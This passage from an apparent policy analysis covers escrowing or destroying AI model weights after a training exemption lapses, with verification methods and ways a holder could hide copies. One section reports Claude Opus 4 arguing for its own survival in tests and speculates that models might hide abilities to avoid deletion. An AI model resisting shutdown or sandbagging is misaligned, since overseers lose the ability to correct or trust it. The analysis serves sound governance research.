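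Escrow also tends to last, as it has for the smallpox virus. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and since the 1980s the only authorised stocks of the virus have been in the United States and Russia. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, recommended destroying them on 30 June 1999. In 1999 it postponed their destruction until 2002 at the latest, to allow more research. In 2002 it extended the research without setting another date, and both countries still have the virus.

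Each delay had a respectable reason. Scientists wanted the live virus to test drugs and vaccines, and in 2018 the United States approved tecovirimat, the first drug for treating smallpox. Governments also worried that someone else might have a secret stock. Those who wanted to destroy the virus replied that an accident at either laboratory could bring back a disease that had killed hundreds of millions of people. Because the stocks would be kept until governments agreed otherwise, the lack of agreement favored those who wanted to keep them.

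Researchers will always have another experiment to run on escrowed weights, and if two rival governments each hold a copy, neither will want to give it up first. If the authority means escrow to be temporary, it needs to set an end date that takes effect without a new agreement.

### Destruction

Only destroying the holder's copy of the weights removes the risk that someone will later steal or misuse it, and the chemical treaties offer a precedent for requiring this. Under Article 6 of the *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001), stocks of a listed chemical become waste once no exemption allows anyone to use them, unless the state may still export them. The state must then have the chemical destroyed or irreversibly transformed. It may use another environmentally sound disposal method if destruction is not the better option or the material contains little of the chemical,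 but it may not allow recovery, recycling or reuse. Korea's firefighting foam will fall under this rule when its exemptions end.

Article 6 applies automatically, even if the owner made or bought the chemical lawfully. The same rule in a training pause would require a developer to destroy a finished medical model as soon as the exemption lapsed. That rule makes sense for a foam, which the owner bought to use up, but makes little sense for a model, which is the lasting product that the exemption was for.

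The ban on reuse is easier to apply to model weights. A developer ordered to destroy a model should not be able to distil it first or use its weights as the starting point for another. The *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* also exempts chemicals used for laboratory-scale research or as reference standards. The authority cannot copy that exception so easily, because one copy of the weights is as dangerous as many, whereas a few grams of a pesticide are too little to poison a river.

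American regulators have ordered companies to delete AI models as well as the data behind them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has done this in several cases:

| Company | Year | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum | 2021 | Face recognition on users' photos without proper consent | Face-recognition models built with users' photos |
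| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and Kurbo | 2022 | Collecting young children's data without parental consent | Algorithms built with that data |
| Ring | 2023 | Staff and contractors viewing customers' private videos | Models built from videos it had reviewed unlawfully |
| Rite Aid | 2023 | Face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves | Images, and the models built from them |
| Avast | 2024 | Selling customers' browsing data | Algorithms built from that data |

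These orders rest on the principle that a company should not keep what it gained by breaking the law. That principle clearly applies to a developer with a hidden cluster, but not to one whose exemption was revoked through no fault of its own. The orders are a limited precedent for frontier models because all five companies settled, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could force deletion on a company that resisted. The models were also specialised tools that cost far less than a frontier training run. The FTC required Everalbum to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, which gives some assurance but still relies on the company's word.

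An authority that destroys a model's weights cannot reverse the decision if it was a mistake. Under the invented figures used earlier, 19% of models that set off two independent alarms are still safe. Destroying every such model would therefore destroy those safe ones too, along with the best evidence of the mistake.

A developer that destroys a model's weights but keeps its data and code can train the model again. The same problem arises in the debate over whether to destroy the last vials of smallpox. In 2017 a Canadian team announced that it had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from DNA it had ordered by mail, so destroying the vials would no longer guarantee that smallpox was gone. Training the medical model again would cost $13.9 million today, and about $1.5 million in two years if training methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year. About a month after that, the run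 would need less than 1e24 FLOP and would no longer require an exemption.

At that rate, destroying the weights delays an equivalent model by only about two years. The delay could be much longer if the pause slows research on algorithms, as MIRI intends, or if governments lower the thresholds in time. Even two years matters for a model that could help make a pathogen, since that may be enough time to develop a vaccine or tighten controls on laboratories. When the authority seals or destroys the weights, it should do the same to the data that gave the model its dangerous ability. Otherwise, the delay will last only until someone rents another cluster.

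### Moral concern for the model

Another objection to destroying the weights is that the model itself might have interests. At least one leading developer now takes this into account. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to preserve the weights of every model that Anthropic releases publicly or makes significant use of internally, for at least as long as the company exists. The company gives four reasons: safety, users who value a particular model, research on older models, and the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences or experiences. It calls the last the most speculative.

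Anthropic also promised to interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, but it did not promise to act on those preferences. Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company kept the model available to paying users and, on request, to developers. It also gave Opus 3 a newsletter after the model expressed an interest in sharing its reflections. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models, because the cost of serving them rises roughly in proportion to the number of models, although preserving the weights alone costs very little.

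Starlight (2026) objects to retirement itself in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an essay written on behalf of a research group called Anima Labs. Starlight argues that many older Claude models are strongly averse to retirement and that ignoring this is disrespectful. Newer models show less aversion, but Starlight suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic in ways that damage them. Escrow would not meet this objection, because a model in escrow does not run either.

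What a model writes about its own shutdown is weak evidence of what, if anything, it experiences. Models learn from human writing, which often expresses fear of death, and developers also train them on how to talk about themselves. Starlight's reading of the newer models is also hard to test, because it treats both aversion to shutdown and the absence of aversion as signs of harm. The question is still open, so it is sensible to avoid irreversible steps when they are easy to avoid. Anthropic similarly describes preservation as a way to keep from "irreversibly closing any doors".

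The possibility that a model might have an interest in being preserved is a good reason to prefer escrow to destruction when the model is harmless. It also makes destruction an odd penalty for a developer's misconduct, because destruction might harm the model, which broke no rule. But such a speculative interest should not decide whether to destroy a model that could help kill thousands of people.

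Anthropic's safety argument may be more important in practice. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement and misbehaved in worrying ways when the scenario left it no other way to survive. If a capable model learned that failing a checkpoint meant deletion, it might have a reason to hide its abilities. Developers would have a similar reason not to look for those abilities. A rule that puts the weights in escrow first, and destroys them only after a further decision or a fixed period, would reduce both incentives but not remove them.

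Anthropic's promise to keep model weights leaves out much of what an exemption would produce, such as half-trained snapshots that nobody has released or used. A small developer's promise to keep weights for the lifetime of the company could be worth very little, since the company might not survive a revocation. If a holder has made such a promise, the exemption should specify that an order to destroy the weights overrides it.

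### What the treaty drafts and bills provide

The MIRI draft is much stricter about chips than about weights. A broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until the treaty's technical body has certified its destruction, and nobody may salvage its parts without permission. The draft has no comparable procedure for a model. The council's listed remedies for a state that has broken the agreement include giving up AI hardware but do not mention weights.

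One clause in the draft treaty comes close to covering the weights of exempted models. A state that withdraws must help to show that it will be unable to deploy AI systems above the treaty's thresholds, which would include an exempted model trained with 1e25 FLOP. But the draft relies on removing or disabling the state's large chip clusters, and eight leftover chips would be enough to run the medical model. Scher and colleagues argue for stopping before anyone trains a dangerous model, because governments would otherwise have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would take more invasive measures. Every exemption for a large training run carries some risk of producing such a model.

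Miotti's draft bans possession of models above a threshold but has no procedure for disposing of them. It also bans transfers, so on a literal reading a holder could not hand the weights to an escrow agent. The parties would review the threshold at least once a year and expect to lower it as training becomes more efficient. Each reduction could make it illegal for developers and hospitals to keep models they had held lawfully.

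The American bills of 2026 mainly concern release and use. An order that blocks a release leaves the weights with the developer, which in effect is retention with limits.

### Matching the option to the case

The table gives a default for each situation. "Dangerous" means that two different kinds of test have found a serious danger.

| | No serious danger found | One alarm, or tests incomplete | Dangerous |
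|---|---|---|---|
| Finished before the exemption lapsed | Holder keeps the weights, with limits on purpose and further training | Use only at a monitored site until a second test | Escrow for one year, then destruction |
| Unfinished when it lapsed | Holder keeps the latest snapshot and may use it for approved purposes; further training needs a new exemption | Escrow until a second test or a new exemption | Escrow for one year, then destruction |
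| No-fault revocation | Limited use, or escrow if the holder cannot secure the weights | Escrow until a second test | Escrow for one year, then destruction |
| Revocation for fault | Holder loses the weights; another institution may run the model for existing users | Escrow outside the holder's control | Destruction as soon as appeals are over |

The year of escrow in the last column gives the holder time to appeal and researchers time to study the model. The authority could extend it once, for a named project, if a panel of outside experts agreed. Without that agreement, the weights would be destroyed. The smallpox stocks have the opposite default, and have survived because there has been no agreement to destroy them. If theft looks likely, the authority should not wait a year to have the weights destroyed.

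The most contentious case is probably one where the developer is at fault but the model is harmless. The FTC's approach would be to destroy the model. But if a developer lied about its compute budget and the model turns out to be good at predicting drug interactions, destroying it would also hurt patients. Moving the weights to a public hospital or research institute would let patients keep benefiting from the model after the developer lost it. The developer could object that the government had given its trade secrets to someone else, so the exemption would have to state in advance that revocation could lead to such a transfer.

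None of these defaults protects against a copy that someone has already stolen. If the authority knows that criminals have the day-12 snapshot, destroying the developer's copy may do harm, because defenders could have used it to learn what the stolen copy can do.

### Why the rule should come with the exemption

The authority should write these defaults into the exemption when granting it. A developer told at the start that it might lose the weights has a weaker claim for compensation than one that finds out later, for the reasons that decided *McCutchen* and *Monsanto*. Early notice also lets the developer warn its customers, and lets hospitals decide whether to depend on a model that the authority might withdraw.

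Timing also affects bargaining, because before training starts nobody knows whether the model will be valuable or dangerous. The developer and the governments on the council therefore have less reason to argue for a rule that suits one particular outcome. On day 20 the developer has a model that might be worth $50 million, its government may want the model for itself, and a rival government may want it destroyed. Governments set a deadline for destroying the smallpox stocks long after the two laboratories had acquired the virus, and could postpone it whenever they met.

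A rule fixed in advance will sometimes be wrong. New research might show that a finished model the holder has kept for a year is dangerous, or that an escrowed one is harmless. The conditions on the weights therefore have to outlast the exemption. Otherwise the authority would lose its power over the weights when the exemption lapsed, which is when it would most need that power. The conditions must also let the authority retest the model and let the holder ask for milder terms. Moving to a stricter option should require new evidence about the model and, if the holder is not at fault, compensation for the holder.

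Some of the work has to start before the exemption ends. The register of copies has to begin with the first snapshot, because an inspector cannot reconstruct on day 45 where 29 days of backups went.

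## Carrying out and checking destruction or escrow

An order to destroy or seal a model has to reach every copy, and the copies differ in size. The medical model's 200 billion weights take up 400 gigabytes. A full snapshot takes about 14 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight, 4 for a more precise version that many training systems keep, and 8 for the optimiser state. That comes to 2.8 terabytes per snapshot, or about 81 terabytes for 29 daily snapshots.

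The 400 gigabytes of finished weights are the bigger problem. An inspector could watch the developer destroy 99.5% of the stored data and still miss the finished model. Over a 10-gigabit network link, the developer could copy the weights off site in just over five minutes, while the full set of snapshots would take about 18 hours. The developer could also hide the weights on site. If each of the cluster's 1,250 eight-chip servers has 30 terabytes of disk, the total is 37.5 petabytes, almost 94,000 times the size of the weights.

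### Tracing the copies

Inspectors can start from the register of copies and compare it with the records of the storage system, the backup service and the network. A search might go as follows:

1. The holder switches off automatic copying and deletion.
2. Inspectors search every drive for files whose digital fingerprints match a registered snapshot.
3. They examine other large files that could contain weights, because compressing or encrypting a model changes its fingerprint.
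4. They follow each recorded transfer to backup sites, cloud providers and the teams that tested the model at checkpoints. The authority's own evaluators may hold copies too.
5. They run the surrendered model on earlier checkpoint tests, to make sure that the holder has not handed over a decoy.

Even a careful search cannot prove that no copy exists. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the unequal burden of proving a negative among the challenges of checking AI agreements. The authority should therefore certify which places it searched and what it found, and should not declare that the model is gone.

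### Wiping and destroying drives

The current American guidance on removing data from storage is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released it on 26 September 2025 to replace a 2014 edition. It leaves most technical details to other standards, such as IEEE 2883, but keeps its own advice on destroying encryption keys. The public draft of July 2025, by Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), explains the main methods and their weaknesses:

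| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | Software writes new data over the old | Flash drives have spare areas that ordinary writing cannot reach |
| Built-in erase command | The drive erases all its storage, including spare areas | The user has to trust the manufacturer |
| Destroying the encryption key | The data stay on the drive, but nobody can read them | A surviving copy of the key makes the data readable again |
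| Burning or melting the drive | Nothing readable remains | The owner cannot reuse the drive |

Some familiar ways of destroying data do not work well. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against overwriting a drive many times, because the extra passes add very little protection. They recommend shredding only for the least sensitive data, because modern drives store so much in a small area. Shooting a hole through a drive can leave part of it readable in a laboratory.

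Destroying the encryption key takes a fraction of a second and makes every copy of the data encrypted with it unreadable, including copies that inspectors never find. This works only if the holder encrypted the data before storing them and no copy of the key survives. A typical key is 32 bytes long, short enough to write on a piece of paper.

That is a serious problem because NIST wrote its guidance for owners who want their data gone, whereas a developer losing a $13.9 million model may want to keep it. The exemption should therefore require a tamper-resistant device, controlled jointly by the developer and the authority, to create the key before training starts and never release it. Even then, the weights must be readable inside the chips during training, and someone with enough access could copy them from there.

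Inspectors could combine the methods by first destroying the key, then using the built-in erase command on every drive in the cluster and burning the drives that held snapshots. At an illustrative $100 per terabyte, replacing 81 terabytes of snapshot storage would cost about $8,000, compared with $3.75 million for every drive in the cluster.

Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend a certificate for each drive that lists its serial number, the method and tool used, and the name of the person who checked the result. They warn that if an organisation has lost track of some drives, its certificates show only that it wiped the drives they list. An inspector should therefore compare the certificates with purchase records from the start of the run.

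### Proofs of secure erasure

A proof of secure erasure lets an inspector who doesn't trust a machine check that it has wiped its memory. The machine fills its memory with random-looking data that the inspector specifies. The inspector then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and allows too little time to recalculate them or fetch them from elsewhere. If the answers are correct and arrive in time, the memory was almost certainly full of the inspector's data, with hardly any room for a model.

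The machine could cheat by keeping the model and having another device store the random data. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, explain that earlier protocols ruled this out by assuming that the machine was cut off from outside help. Their own three protocols allow for a helper as long as it is far enough away to cause a detectable delay.

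These methods come from research on small devices. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) tested seven protocols on three microcontrollers and found them feasible, although none was best in every setting. The largest device had 440 kilobytes of memory, about a millionth the size of the medical weights.

AI servers are much harder to wipe. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* reports experiments with Nvidia H200 chips and estimates that wiping the working memory of one GB200 unit, a newer Nvidia system, would take about 43 minutes, or about 24 hours with its disks included. In the disk test, a one-terabyte drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes per second averaged only about 170. At that speed, wiping a server in the medical cluster with 30 terabytes of disk would take about 50 hours, and leaving the chips idle would cost about $1 million.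 Writing to several drives at once could shorten the wipe.

samdorey also stresses that all the machines have to be wiped together, since the holder could otherwise move the model from one to the next. Suppose the holder hides the 400 gigabytes on one 30-terabyte server. Each random check has a 1.3% chance of landing on the missing part, so 225 checks would catch the holder about 95% of the time. Spreading the weights evenly across all 1,250 servers would not help, because 225 checks on each server would still give about a 95% chance of at least one wrong answer.

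Small unwiped areas across many servers could still hold the weights. samdorey expects to leave less than one gibibyte unwiped, mostly for the operating system. If each of the 1,250 servers had that much left, together they could store the weights three times. Switching off the power would clear ordinary working memory, but inspectors would have to check the disks and firmware chips separately. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes a related test of whether data are in a chip's own memory. The test works without trusted firmware but gives only statistical evidence.

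A successful proof shows that a particular machine had almost no room for the model at the time of the test, but it does not rule out a copy made the week before or a drive in an employee's desk. Bursuc and colleagues also distinguish their protocols from tools that protect against the recovery of erased data in a laboratory. Inspectors should use these proofs for machines that will stay in service, and should destroy the drives that held the snapshots.

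### Putting the weights in escrow

If the authority encrypts the weights for escrow, it mainly has to protect the key. Threshold secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, divides a key among several people so that a set number of them can rebuild it together, but any smaller group learns nothing about it.

Suppose any three of five key-holders should be able to recover the secret number 7. The arithmetic uses only the numbers 0 to 10 and wraps around like a clock, so 11 becomes 0 and 12 becomes 1. A computer picks a random formula that gives 7 when x is 0, in this case x² + x + 7. Each key-holder receives the result for a different value of x:

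| Key-holder (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 9 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 4 |

Three shares are enough to work out the formula and therefore the secret. For key-holders 1, 2 and 3, the calculation is 3 × 9 − 3 × 2 + 8 = 29, which wraps around to 7. Key-holders 1 and 2 alone get 21 plus an unknown number from 0 to 10. Each possible number gives a different secret, so all eleven secrets remain equally likely. The method is the same for a real key, which is a number with up to 78 digits.

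Splitting the decryption key into five shares, any three of which can recover it, protects against both theft and loss. If each share has a 5% chance of being stolen over ten years, and the thefts are independent, the chance that thieves obtain at least three is about 0.12%. If the shares have the same independent risk of being lost, the chance of losing access to the file is also about 0.12%, since it stays usable until three shares are gone. With a single key, each risk would be 5%.

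The choice of key-holders matters as much as the mathematics. The developer, its government, a rival government, the treaty's technical agency and a scientific academy in a neutral country might each hold one share. But if the two governments control the agency, they could open the file whenever they both wanted the model. Giving the agency's share to a second neutral institution would prevent this. If the developer has lost its exemption through its own fault, its share should go to someone else.

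The escrow agreement should allow the weights to be opened only for listed purposes, such as an appeal, an approved research project, a comparison with a suspected stolen copy, or the model's return to the developer. Each request should name the people involved, the tests, the end date and the results that may leave the site. Once three key-holders have combined their shares, anyone who sees the key can copy it, so they should combine the shares inside a secure machine. The machine should afterwards encrypt the weights with a new key and destroy the old version.

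Sealed weights need no network connection and can stay on a drive in a vault, with a second drive elsewhere in case the first fails. They are most exposed when researchers open them. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* describes a joint report with the research organisation RAND that identifies 38 ways to attack a model's weights and defines five levels of security. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that the highest level should withstand attacks by the most capable states, and that more than 50 participants are working on a standard for it.

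RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for running trained models at that level. It strictly separates the system's parts and uses one-way data links. A similar design would suit research on escrowed models, because test questions have to go in and only short results have to come out. A treaty would probably need just one or two such sites, so the expense would be easier to justify than if every developer had to build one.

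### What verification research can add

Most research on checking AI agreements focuses on chips, because frontier training needs thousands of them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to check how a country uses its chips: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work. They expect the technical methods to remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress, while the methods that rely on people could start sooner.

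Methods that rely on people are probably less effective at detecting a hidden copy than a hidden training run. Baker and colleagues note that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. A large secret run needs many engineers, while one person can copy a file. Whistleblowers are more likely to help once the holder starts using the copy, since more people will then know about it.

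Snapshots logged during training can help show that a surrendered model is genuine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors repeat parts of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. For the medical model, they could load the day-19 snapshot, repeat one day of training and compare the result with the day-20 snapshot. This would take about 3.4e23 FLOP. Small differences in how chips round numbers could prevent an exact match, so the inspectors would have to agree on a tolerance beforehand.

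A log of network traffic could reveal a copy leaving the site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes devices that record a fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a data centre. The operator keeps the original data, and auditors can later ask to check any part of it at a facility that protects the operator's secrets. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.01% were false, the chance would fall to 27%.

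Random checks could therefore miss a 400-gigabyte transfer from a data centre that serves millions of users. Training requires sending out much less data, so the authority could cap the daily total for a training run and investigate anything above it. The design is not yet a working product, and Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone else guards the building.

Scher and Thiergart see promise in using strong security to keep weights inside a data centre and monitoring the site closely. Inspectors could do this with cameras, searches at the door and visits, without waiting for new chips. Scher and colleagues already propose giving inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips, and the same inspectors could take on these tasks. Like the register of copies, this monitoring must start before the exemption ends.

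None of these methods will help once the weights are public. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and finds that most of the hardware methods best suited to a treaty still need research or remain speculative. An exemption should therefore forbid releasing the weights unless the authority is willing to give up control of the model permanently.

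### How much time destruction buys

Suppose the authority destroys every copy of the medical model in December 2026. The table shows the estimated cost of training an equally capable model later, assuming training efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite. The last column instead uses Epoch AI's range of two to six times a year.

| Date | Compute needed | Time on the medical cluster | Chip cost | Range |
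|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 1e25 FLOP | 29 days | $13.9 million | – |
| December 2027 | 3.3e24 FLOP | 10 days | $4.6 million | $2.3–6.9 million |
| December 2028 | 1.1e24 FLOP | 3 days | $1.5 million | $0.4–3.5 million |

The estimates hold chip prices at $2 an hour and leave out salaries and data. They also assume that the developer can use the latest methods. A developer that has only its old code will need the full 1e25 FLOP again.

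The delay also depends on how many chips the developer can get. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, would need about 50 years to repeat the original run at the medical cluster's speed per chip. At a threefold yearly gain, a developer working in secret would do best to wait about 3.6 years and then train for about 11 months, producing an equivalent model about four and a half years after the destruction. A developer with a large cluster could produce one in a month if nobody stopped it, so destroying the weights causes little delay unless the pause itself is enforced.

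A surviving late snapshot could cut the delay to days, and a surviving copy of the finished weights would eliminate it. The authority should therefore spend more effort finding late snapshots than proving it has wiped every early one.

The developer's knowledge is even harder to remove. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), explains that knowledge of the techniques behind AI progress is spread across code, documents, messages and people, which makes it far harder to contain than weights. Inspectors can seal the medical developer's code, but its engineers will remember which settings worked and which experiments failed. An order barring them from working elsewhere would be hard to enforce and unfair to people who had done nothing wrong.

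Someone may also have used the model's output to train other models before the authority acted. Generating a billion tokens takes about 4e20 FLOP, which the medical cluster could perform in less than two minutes at its training speed. The text would take up about four gigabytes, a hundredth of the size of the weights. Training on it would not reproduce the whole model, but could pass on a narrow skill, including a dangerous one. Inspectors should therefore look for large collections of the model's output as well as the weights.

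### Signs of incomplete compliance

Most signs of a hidden copy also have innocent explanations, so an inspector needs a way to tell them apart:

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A snapshot is missing from the numbered series | The save failed | Error logs and the storage system's own records |
| The surrendered model scores differently on earlier tests | Different test software | Repeat the test with the original software |
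| Drives on the purchase list are missing | The holder returned faulty drives | Serial numbers and the supplier's records |
| About 400 or 100 gigabytes left the site, perhaps in small pieces | A routine backup | The destination and the original data |
| Someone deleted logs or switched off a camera | Maintenance | Who approved it, and whether it followed an alarm or suspension |
| Someone used the encryption key after the sealing | An automatic process | The key device's own log |
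| Eight or more chips draw power with no declared work | Another customer's job | A visit, and an inspection of the chips' memory |
| A new model makes the same unusual mistakes | Both models learned from the same data | The new model's training records |
| Staff give conflicting accounts of who had access | Poor memory | Separate interviews and door records |

The timing of a warning sign can be more informative than the sign. A transfer of 400 gigabytes on an ordinary Sunday may be the weekly backup, but the same transfer an hour after a failed evaluation would justify an immediate visit. Inspectors should also return unannounced after the certificates are signed. A holder that has hidden the weights benefits only by running or selling them, and it may wait to do so until the inspections seem to be over.
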